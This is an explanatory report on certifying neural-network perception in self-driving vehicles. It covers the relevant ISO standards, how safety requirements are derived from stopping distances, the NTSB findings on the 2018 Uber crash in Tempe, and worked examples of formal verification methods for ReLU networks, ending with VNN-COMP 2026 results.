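# Certifying the safety of learned perception in self-driving vehicles: formal verification and traceable system description

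## What is being certified, and two ways to argue for it

A self-driving vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Its learned perception uses neural networks to turn data from cameras, radar or laser scanners into a list of pedestrians, vehicles, lanes and signs. Certification means establishing that the networks, and the system around them, are safe enough for public roads. Under type approval, an authority permits a manufacturer to sell a vehicle type after assessing the evidence, and it may designate a testing body, called a technical service, to carry out the assessments. The evidence has to match the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the manufacturer designed the system to drive in.

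Engineers have long experience of certifying software that people write, but a neural network's behaviour comes from training on examples. Two approaches have developed in response. One is to prove mathematical properties of the network. The other is to document the system so that an assessor can trace every safety claim to its evidence, and to build the vehicle so that no single wrong output causes a crash.

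### From a camera frame to the brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a pedestrian emergency braking system, SMIRK, in enough detail for a reader to follow one frame from the camera to the brakes. SMIRK runs only in a simulator and assists a human driver, so it is not an ADS, but it shows where a learned component fits in a braking decision. Its ODD is deliberately limited to a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

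When the radar detects an object ahead, a short program calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their present motion. If that time is under four seconds (about 78 metres from a stationary object at the car's top speed), the program sends the latest 752-by-480-pixel camera frame to the pedestrian detector.

The detector is a neural network, a mathematical function built in layers. In the notation of *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), layer $i$ computes $z^{(i)} = \sigma(W^{(i)} z^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)})$. It multiplies the previous layer's output by a table of weights $W^{(i)}$, adds constants $b^{(i)}$, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$. The first input, $z^{(0)}$, is the image. SMIRK's detector has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters. A training procedure, not an engineer, set their values. It ran labelled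 images through the network, measured the error in each output and adjusted the weights to reduce it. These images, the training data, show simulated figures walking across or along the road at scripted speeds, angles and distances.

For each possible pedestrian, the detector outputs a box and a confidence score. A score above 0.448 counts as a person. The team tuned this threshold on held-back development images, where it kept false detections to about one per thousand.

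The frame then goes to a runtime monitor, a component that checks the network's inputs, internal activity or outputs while the vehicle drives. SMIRK's monitor is a second network that compresses the image and tries to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data, so the system discards the detection. SMIRK skips this check for objects closer than 10 metres, where the results were highly unreliable. The system then applies a few hand-written rules, such as rejecting pedestrians detected in mid-air. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes at full force.

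SMIRK can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for one who isn't there (ghost braking). It brakes only if every stage's check passes, so each added check reduces ghost braking but creates another way to miss a person. The team rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. An ADS can't rely on an attentive driver, and Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, list the human fallback first among the assumptions of traditional safety engineering that no longer hold.

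A full ADS also has more stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a typical one that merges camera, lidar, radar, positioning and map data, classifies what it detects, predicts how other road users will move, and generates candidate trajectories. A separate checker can approve the result, reject it or switch to a minimal-risk fallback. In an end-to-end system, a single trained model replaces most of those stages and turns sensor data into driving decisions.

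### Where conventional assurance breaks down

The established method for ordinary vehicle software is ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers start from a hazard, such as a failure to brake, and rate it by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and how well a driver could control it. The rating, from A to D, determines how rigorous the work must be. They derive a safety goal from the hazard, then requirements, a design and code, and test each level against the matching requirements. The method depends on requirements that engineers can write out in full, code that a reviewer can read, and tests that trace back to a requirement.

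The first problem is with the requirements. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that "identify pedestrians" is a good top-level requirement and that it traces to a hazard. But refining it requires a specification (a precise statement of the property that the system must have), and they ask, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" People grasp the category partly through examples, so engineers can write only fragments of a specification. One fragment is that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, which helps rule out false detections. The training set has to stand in for the rest, and it is always incomplete. SMIRK's detector, for example, learned to recognize pedestrians from three simulated adults.

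Readable code does not help much either. A reviewer can read every line of the program that runs SMIRK's detector and find nothing wrong, because the program only multiplies and adds. Whether the car brakes for a child depends on 7.5 million numbers that a reader cannot interpret. Salay and colleagues also note that retraining, even on the same data, can produce a structurally different network, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

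Testing still applies to learned components, but it provides weaker evidence of safety. For written code, engineers measure how much of the program their tests have run. This measure is nearly useless for a network because a single image runs almost all of its code. A failed test in written software reveals a bug to fix, whereas developers expect a network to fail some tests because it has an error rate. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units and found that about 40% did not apply to a trained component at all, such as the rule against using a variable name twice. Others, such as deliberately injecting faults, apply unchanged. The researchers found end-to-end systems the hardest to reconcile with the standard, which calls for a stable hierarchy of components that an end-to-end model lacks, and advised against encouraging such systems.

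Industry had reached much the same view. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, reviewed 64 papers, held six workshops with Swedish automotive companies and surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical fields, 20 of them in the automotive sector. They concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). The workshops left basic questions open, such as whether a network is a software unit or a component, and whether an engineer can treat a misclassification as a hardware failure and use the standard's target rates for those. It was also unclear what the standard's requirement of complete test coverage means for a network. Only 10 of the 49 respondents thought their organisation well prepared. The survey dates from the summer of 2017 and drew on the researchers' own contacts, so it reflects the views of a mostly European group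 at that time, not the present state of the industry.

Borg and colleagues thought that the gap called for new standards. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) argued, more mildly, that ISO 26262 leaves so much room for interpretation that engineers could define equivalent methods for neural networks within it. ISO, the international standards body, eventually kept ISO 26262 and added new documents alongside it.

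### Which ISO standard covers what

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic equipment, including software. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* (2018) explicitly excludes from the standard's scope how well the equipment performs when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, because the specification has gaps or the performance falls short. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to the parts of a vehicle that use AI, and centres on a safety argument made for the particular project.

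In SMIRK, ISO 26262 covers a memory fault that blanks the camera image. ISO 21448 covers the case where the camera, processor and program all work as designed, but a real pedestrian gets a score of 0.44 and the car does not brake. Following the division of labour in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the detector itself, while the radar program, which contains no AI, would stay under ISO 26262.

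*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that neither of the older standards explicitly mentions deep neural networks. It rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most complete guidance on machine learning, but finds that the standards together do not cover every known limitation of these networks.

### A guarantee over a set of inputs

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. Kwiatkowska and Zhang write the property for a network $f$ as a pair of conditions, where every input $x$ that satisfies the first must give an output $f(x)$ that satisfies the second. An algorithm then proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer.

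Researchers most often check for local robustness, which means that the output stays acceptable for all small changes of a given kind to one input. Formally, given an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a bound $\varepsilon$, the network is locally robust at $x$ if it assigns $y$ to every image $x'$ with $\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show why such a guarantee is needed with a dashboard image of a red traffic light. Changing one pixel to green changed the network's output from red to green.

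Tests cannot rule out that sort of failure, because even tiny changes to a single frame produce too many possible images to check one by one, whereas a proof covers all of them. If each pixel in a frame of SMIRK's size is treated as one brightness value that can stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible images has more than 172,000 digits.

The methods engineers use to verify written software do not transfer directly to learned models because, as the University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* explains, the design of a learning system determines how it learns but not what it will learn. The new methods for learned models require a lot of computation, and their guarantee covers only the stated set of inputs.

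### An argument that a person can challenge

A traceable system description links each safety claim to requirements, design choices, data, tests and results. It usually takes the form of a safety case, which Rueß and Burton, following a British defence standard, define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application and operating environment. The links let a human assessor dispute specific parts of the argument. For example, SMIRK's documentation records that every child in the simulator's catalogue of figures is a boy and every road worker is a man. An assessor who reads this can ask for tests with girls and female workers, which they might not otherwise think to request.

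Documentation alone cannot make a car brake, so this approach also relies on different decision channels. A decision channel is one path from sensing to a decision such as braking, and channels may differ in their sensors, data or method. Salay and colleagues suggested using redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, and treating disagreement between them as a warning. Rueß and Burton describe a conventional control channel beside the learned one, with a monitor that switches to the conventional channel when the learned channel's output is unsafe. They add that such designs suit only a fairly small class of functions with limited autonomy. The main threat is common-cause failure, in which several channels fail at once for the same reason, as when two recognisers are behind the same dirty windscreen.

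### What each side finds missing in the other

Someone who favours proof may see a safety case as just a well-organised set of samples. Its tests cover finitely many inputs, however clearly they are linked to the claims, and a persuasive document may lead an assessor to believe something false. Kwiatkowska and Zhang hold that provable guarantees are essential wherever a wrong automated decision can do serious harm, and they mention the human tendency to overtrust automation.

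Advocates of traceable argument object that formal proofs address the wrong thing. Proving that a network is robust around one photograph of a pedestrian doesn't establish how it will handle the next pedestrian, and nobody can write a formula that covers them all. Worse, a correct verdict about the network may be a poor guide to the car's safety. The SMIRK team counted a detection as false when the predicted box overlapped the true one by less than half, but in some of these cases the box was merely too large or too small, and braking would have been right.

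The second objection seems more serious for perception, since it would stand even if computers were fast enough to verify any network. Proof can still be useful, but somebody has to argue separately that the proven property matters for the hazard. Kwiatkowska and Zhang themselves assume that safety assurance also needs regulated processes and clear accountability.

In 2019 the two camps were divided roughly between university and industry. Borg and colleagues found that formal methods were the most common kind of solution proposed in the literature they reviewed. The practitioners put simulated test cases first, and workshop participants favoured safety cages, which are monitors that hand control to a conventional channel when an input looks unfamiliar.

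Many engineers now combine the approaches. Rueß and Burton sketch a safety case for an autonomous spacecraft in which network verification, conventional verification of the planner and runtime monitoring each support part of the argument. The University of York's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* reports on a system that warns distracted drivers. Its developers used network verification to quantify the uncertainty of the learned perception, so that they could apply traditional verification to the controller that issues the alerts. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) links a safety goal to a formal specification, the specification to the verdicts of a runtime monitor, and those verdicts to a log that an auditor can read.

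## Turning a safety goal into requirements on the network

"Do not hit pedestrians" is a goal for a whole vehicle, and engineers cannot test a neural network against it directly. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur et al., 2026) breaks such goals into parts with the formula $D, S \models R$ from requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system has to do. The requirement, $R$, is that the vehicle avoids collisions with pedestrians. The machine's specification, $S$, sets out what the detector must report and when the controller must brake. $D$ is a set of assumptions about the world, for example that pedestrians are visible. The formula means that if the assumptions are true and the machine meets its specification, the requirement holds. If an assumption is false, the vehicle can hit a pedestrian even though every component meets its specification.

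### From stopping distance to detection range

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a person standing in its lane, and 0.3 seconds pass between the camera taking a picture and the brakes acting. The car covers about 4.2 m in that time. Braking at a steady $a = 7$ m/s² from speed $v$ takes a further $v^2/2a$, or about 13.8 m. The network must therefore recognise the person from at least 18 m away.

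The required distance depends heavily on the assumed road grip and speed. On a slippery road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², it grows to about 28 m. At 70 km/h on a dry road, it is about 33 m. Recognition at 18 m is only just early enough to prevent the collision, so the detector has to work from farther away. At ten frames a second, the car moves 1.4 m between frames, so a designer who wants five chances to recognise the person needs reliable detection from about 24 m.

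*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* sets out such a chain for SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system. The safety goal is that the vehicle must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" led to a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under four seconds, a threshold checked against braking distances. The "only if" led to a requirement to reject images unlike the training data. The detector must also meet numerical targets. It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, must place each one within 50 cm of the true position, and must process at least ten images a second. These targets apply whatever the pedestrian's size, appearance or upright pose. They are deliberately limited to upright poses because SMIRK was not designed for people sitting or lying on the road.

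### From frames to encounters

Suppose the network misses a person in 5% of frames, and that misses in different frames are independent. The probability of five misses in a row is then $0.05^5$, about 3 in 10 million. If misses were independent, then, using half a second of frames would make even a mediocre detector very reliable.

Now suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 is of a kind the network never detects, perhaps someone carrying a large sheet of board. The true failure rate then cannot fall below 1 in 1,000, however many frames the network processes. That is over 3,000 times the calculated figure, yet the miss rate per frame rises only from 5% to 5.1%, which few readers of a test report would notice.

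Every camera has a milder form of this problem. Consecutive frames, a tenth of a second apart, show nearly the same scene, with the same coat against the same background in the same light, so whatever caused a miss in the first frame is probably still present in the second.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a miss rate from a safety target for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The network processes 12 images during the approach, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. If $p$ is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the system fails with probability

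$$P(\text{at least 7 misses}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

This reaches the target when $p$ is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. An earlier assessment of the same system allowed 0.19, but it used a different probability model and a threshold of five detections.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, and argues that engineers may assume independence to set the requirement but not to verify that the network meets it. This restriction is essential because a network could miss every image of one sign in ten and no image of the others. Its miss rate per image would be 0.1, which meets the per-image requirement, but it would fail in one encounter out of ten, which is 500 times the target. Only checking the network against Pai's original requirement, which is stated per taxi operation, would reveal the problem.

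SMIRK's requirements partly address this by specifying that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. If misses were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate would meet this requirement in only about 96% of sequences, so it is stricter than the limit on single frames. But it still allows the detector to miss someone in all five images of one sequence in a hundred. A sequence also lasts only half a second, whereas an encounter is the whole approach to one person. The important figure for safety is the share of encounters in which the network recognises the person too late.

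### Subgroups

A network can score well on average over encounters and still reliably miss one group of people. Bennaceur and colleagues tested a simple braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator, varying one factor at a time. With weather and clothing contrast fixed, the detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger braking, while its detection of adults was comparatively stable. If one in fifty test pedestrians had been a child, a detector that recognised every adult and missed every child would have scored 98% overall.

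Because the researchers had singled out children, they could target repairs at that group. Retraining on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians cut the collision rate from 100% to zero in the previously failed scenarios in normal weather, whereas retraining on 50 examples of failures had almost no effect. The experiments were small, with only five runs for each type of pedestrian in fog. The extra training images also came from the same simulator as the tests, so the result is weak evidence about real children. It does show that a requirement for a named group can reveal a failure and suggest a repair.

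But engineers can write such requirements only for groups they have thought of. In 2018 Uber's self-driving division was testing a system whose design did not account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test vehicles, a modified Volvo, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the system's output from the vehicle's records. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

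| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
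| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The car was traveling at about 44 mph (19.7 m/s). With the 0.3-second delay from the earlier example and braking at 7 m/s², which was also Uber's limit for automatic braking, it would have needed about 34 m to stop, a distance it covered in 1.7 seconds at that speed. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

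The delay came from the way the software used labels. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, which for a vehicle or bicycle was to follow its lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was. The system never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label would have carried no goal of crossing there, but if it had stayed constant, the software might have predicted her path from her speed.

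A frame-by-frame score would have hidden this fault. The system detected some object on the road for more than five seconds, so it would have scored well on detection. Its score for correct labels would have been poor, but would not have shown that each change of label erased the evidence of her movement. A requirement that could have exposed the fault would cover behaviour over time, for example that an object's position history must survive a change of label, or that the system must predict a crossing person's position two seconds ahead to within a metre.

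The system also wrongly assumed that pedestrians would cross only at crosswalks. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing elsewhere. Uber knew of the hazard and trained operators for it, but had not turned it into a requirement on the software that predicted paths.

Once the system recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a design Uber chose because it feared false alarms. By then, full automatic braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the system only sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active, and it avoided the collision in 17 of them. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone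 as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that Uber ran the crash data through a later version, which labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. That version contained other changes, and Uber was testing it on a case it already knew, so the simulation cannot show how much keeping the history contributed.

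### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian in pixels

The requirements so far all use the word "pedestrian". Its meaning is clear enough for a human tester who labels images, but a mathematical proof about a network needs a condition on the network's input, which is a grid of pixel values. Nobody can write down which grids show a pedestrian, because the same person in a different coat, or a few metres closer, produces quite different pixel values.

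The University of York guidance on verifying learned models treats this as a fundamental obstacle. Proof tools need a property stated mathematically, which engineers can supply when they understand the task well enough to program it by hand. The guidance draws on *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), a set of notes from the TIGARS project. Their example of a suitable task is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which existed as a large look-up table before researchers verified a neural network version. Perception has no such earlier version to supply the specification. The guidance concludes that specifications for cameras, lidar and the merging of their data are unbounded and do not lend themselves to provable constraints.

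Researchers had mostly turned to local robustness instead, because it needs no definition of a pedestrian. Bloomfield and colleagues objected that engineers cannot list in advance the images a car will meet, and that the size of the permitted change to each image is arbitrary. Distance in pixel values is also a poor measure of what people see, because two images can be equally far from an original even if one looks identical to it and the other looks plainly different. Bloomfield and colleagues could find no safety claim about an autonomous vehicle that local robustness would support. They suggested that vision may be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for safety, but were more hopeful about planning software.

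Their argument is convincing against any attempt to specify perception completely in pixels, but they go too far in denying local robustness any role. An engineer may want to claim that camera noise below a stated level cannot make the detector lose a particular pedestrian. Local robustness supports that claim, though it is a small part of a safety case.

### Placing the requirement elsewhere

Another approach is to write requirements in terms of the vehicle's state instead of pixels. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, point out that a lane is hard to define by pixel brightness, but the requirement on a lane-keeping car is clear. If the lane has width $W$ and the car's centre is a distance $y$ from the middle, the unsafe states are those with $|y| > 0.5W$. The perception software passes only two numbers to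 the steering controller, the car's distance from the centre line and its angle to the lane. Engineers can ask how large the errors in those numbers may be before the car leaves its lane, and some then prove that the whole vehicle is safe within those error limits.

Rueß and Burton give a general recipe for working backwards in this way. Start with the set $S$ of safe states of the vehicle and its surroundings (a different use of the letter from the specification $S$ above). Calculate every report from perception that would lead the controller to keep the vehicle in $S$. They write this set as $wp(\text{controller})(S)$, where $wp$ stands for "weakest precondition", the least demanding condition that still guarantees the result. The requirement on perception is then

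$$(\forall x \in S)\;\; \text{perception}(x) \in wp(\text{controller})(S).$$

In the 50 km/h example, suppose the controller brakes when the reported distance to a person falls to 20 m. The car needs 18 m to stop, so perception must not overstate the distance by more than 2 m at that point. A slower controller would leave a smaller margin. Rueß and Burton describe the method as an initial idea that still needs testing on demanding real systems.

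This reply makes the requirement precise, but someone still has to connect it to images. Hsieh and colleagues accept that nobody fully knows how a camera image depends on lighting, road surface and other factors, and that it makes no sense to attempt a mathematical proof about that step. They estimate the perception error from samples instead. The reply also suits lanes better than people. A surveyor can measure a car's distance from the centre line, but someone has to decide what counts as a pedestrian before a requirement can specify the distance to one. Requiring the car to avoid any solid object above a certain size removes part of that difficulty, but the car still has to predict where the object will go, which depends on whether it is, for example, a person or a parked bicycle.

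### Choosing a level and spotting a bad requirement

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend starting with the transport service the vehicle belongs to, then assigning requirements to each system and component. Starting there can change what the network has to do. If a shuttle operator limits its vehicles to 30 km/h near a school, the stopping distance falls from 18 m to about 7.5 m, with no change to the network.

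Requirements on the vehicle relate most directly to the harm, but engineers can test them only once the parts work together, and a failed test does not show which component was at fault. Requirements on distances and positions let separate teams work on perception and control, as long as the controller's tolerance for error does not shrink later. An end-to-end system may produce no distance estimate, so its requirements must be set mainly at the vehicle level. Requirements on frames are the easiest to test but relate least directly to the harm. A sound set of requirements uses several levels and records how each number follows from the level above.

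A percentage with no clear unit is a warning sign. SMIRK's first performance requirement is that the detector identify pedestrians "with an accuracy of 93%" within 80 m, but the 93% could be of frames or of people. The team took the figure from an example in published guidance and confirmed by testing that it suited SMIRK. Those tests can show that the target is achievable, but they do not show how it relates to a tolerable number of collisions. Another requirement is that the detector perform as required in all situations within the ODD, which no finite set of tests can confirm.

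A limit on misses needs a matching limit on false alarms, because a detector that reports a pedestrian in every frame never misses one. Uber's designers dealt with false alarms later in the chain, with the one-second pause. In that second the car slowed only from about 43 to 40 mph and covered nearly 19 m, slightly more than the stopping distance in the 50 km/h example.

A requirement that engineers have weakened to fit the system is the hardest fault to spot. Bennaceur and colleagues allow a team to answer a failure by repairing the system, refining the requirement or narrowing the assumptions, and they leave that choice to human judgement. They put extreme fog outside the operating conditions, which is reasonable if the vehicle stays off the road in such fog. But they counted failures in the simulator's 50% fog as genuine, because a car could plausibly encounter it. A team could remove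 the failures with children from its results in the same way, by excluding pedestrians below a certain height, even though the vehicle would still encounter children on the road.

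## How a property of a neural network is proved

Once engineers have expressed a requirement as a condition on numbers, they can give it to a verifier, a program that tries to prove it. The verifier takes a set of permitted inputs, the network with its weights, and a condition on the output. It looks for a counterexample (a permitted input whose output breaks the condition) or shows that none exists.

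A classifier computes a score $f_j$ for each label $j$ and chooses the label with the highest score. Local robustness around an image $x_0$ therefore means that the correct label $y_0$ keeps the highest score:

$$\forall x':\quad \lVert x'-x_0\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f_{y_0}(x') > f_j(x')\ \text{ for every } j\neq y_0.$$

The symbol $\infty$ means that the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. With $\varepsilon = 2/255$, each pixel may independently become up to two brightness steps lighter or darker. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write the same query as a minimisation, which finds the smallest lead that the correct label has over any rival in the region. The network is robust there if that lead is positive. The exact minimum is hard to find, so verifiers usually calculate a value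 that the lead cannot fall below.

The output condition can rule out just one wrong label, a property the University of York guidance describes as targeted robustness. For a braking system, that label might be "no person", since mistaking an adult for a child would matter less.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct verdict instead of returning "unknown".

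### Why ReLU units make proof hard

The nonlinear function in each layer makes the proof difficult. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(h)=\max(0,h)$. The unit is active and outputs $h$ when its input $h$ is positive, and is inactive and outputs zero when $h$ is negative. It is linear in either state, and standard methods can quickly find the largest output of a system made only of linear steps.

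Over a whole set of inputs, some units stay active and others stay inactive, but a unit whose input can be either positive or negative has an uncertain state. An exact analysis may have to solve a separate problem for each combination of uncertain states, which means up to $2^n$ problems for $n$ uncertain units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLU units. If all 300 were uncertain, there would be up to about $2\times10^{90}$ problems.

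Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, by running the network once, but that finding one is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a method that is fast in every case. Their argument turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three statements to be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

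$$1-\text{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

equals 1 when a clause is satisfied and 0 when it is not. The network adds up these values, and the query is whether the total can reach the number of clauses. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

The argument also has to force each input to be (nearly) 0 or 1. The expression Katz and colleagues give for this step allows every value in between, but the result still holds because requiring $x-\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ to be zero allows only 0 and 1. The result concerns the worst case, and many practical queries are far easier.

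### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

Both inputs can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the property to prove is $y\le 0.3$. (The output is simply the difference between the two inputs, ignoring its sign.)

**Interval bounds.** The simplest method computes the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, layer by layer. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 0.2, as does the second. Adding the two upper limits gives $y\le 0.4$, which is correct but too weak to prove the property, so the method returns "unknown". The bound is loose because the method treats the two units as independent, although they depend on the same difference and cannot both output 0.2 at once.

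**Linear relaxation.** A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If a unit's input $h$ ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$, its output never rises above the straight line joining the two ends of its graph:

$$\text{ReLU}(h)\le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(h-l).$$

Here $l=-0.2$ and $u=0.2$, so the line is $0.5h+0.1$. The two units therefore satisfy

$$y\le 0.5(x_1-x_2)+0.1+0.5(x_2-x_1)+0.1=0.2.$$

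The inputs cancel, which proves the property. CROWN and its successors apply this idea to large networks by passing such linear bounds from layer to layer.

These methods also need a line below each unit, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that $\alpha h$ works for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The choice of slope affects how tight the bound is. In the example, slopes of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second give only $y\ge -0.2$, while equal slopes give the exact limit, $y\ge 0$. The version called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes automatically to tighten the bounds.

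**Exact solving.** Splitting the problem into two cases shows that the true maximum of $y$ is 0.2. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the second unit outputs zero and $y=x_1-x_2$, which is at most $0.6-0.4=0.2$. By symmetry, the same limit holds if $x_1<x_2$. The inputs $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.4$ give $y=0.2$, so no smaller limit holds.

Mixed-integer programming hands the cases to a general-purpose solver. In the encoding that Kwiatkowska and Zhang give, each uncertain unit has a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1, and its output $z$ must satisfy

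$$z\ge 0,\quad z\ge h,\quad z\le u\,\delta,\quad z\le h-l(1-\delta).$$

Setting $\delta=1$ forces $z=h$, and setting $\delta=0$ forces $z=0$. The solver then looks for values that meet all these constraints and also make $y>0.3$. None exist, which proves the property.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. Reluplex, the SMT solver that Katz and colleagues built, begins by letting some units have outputs that do not match their inputs. It repairs these mismatches one at a time and splits a unit into two cases only if repeated repairs fail. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that delaying the splits helps in practice, although the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

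**Branch and bound.** The leading tools combine quick bounds with case splitting. To see why, change the network to

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

with the same input ranges, and try to prove $y\le 0.25$. Both units again have inputs between −0.2 and 0.2. Interval bounds give 0.4, and the linear relaxation gives $y\le x_1-0.3\le 0.3$. Neither is enough.

The next step is to split on the sign of $x_1+x_2-1$. Where it is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the relaxation gives $y\le 0.2$, which proves that branch. Where it is positive, the relaxation still gives only $y\le 0.3$, so the second unit must be split too. If $x_1\ge x_2$, then $y=2x_1-1\le 0.2$. Otherwise $y=x_1+x_2-1\le 0.2$. The proof takes three cases instead of the four needed to check every combination. In a large network, proving a branch early can avoid an enormous number of cases.

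*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex in the same terms, since Reluplex also splits problems and uses simplified versions to rule out branches. A tool can also split the range of an input, which suits the aircraft networks, with their five inputs, better than networks that take images with thousands of pixels.

Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete when used alone. SMT, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound are in principle complete for ReLU networks, but a tool that uses them can run out of time before it proves or disproves the property.

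### What the tools can solve

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on the same queries and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 queries in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound on a graphics processor. The β refers to a technique that incorporates each case's conditions, such as $x_1\ge x_2$, into the linear bounds.

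It solved 3,164 queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the queries came from one sentence-classification set, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Without that set, it solved 91%. The table gives the winner's results on some of the sets.

| Network's task | Parameters | Time limit per query | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
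| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Object detection (reduced YOLO) | not stated | 5 min on average | 66 | 0 | 6 |
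| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The methods for checking the aircraft networks have improved. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within the limit of about two minutes per query.

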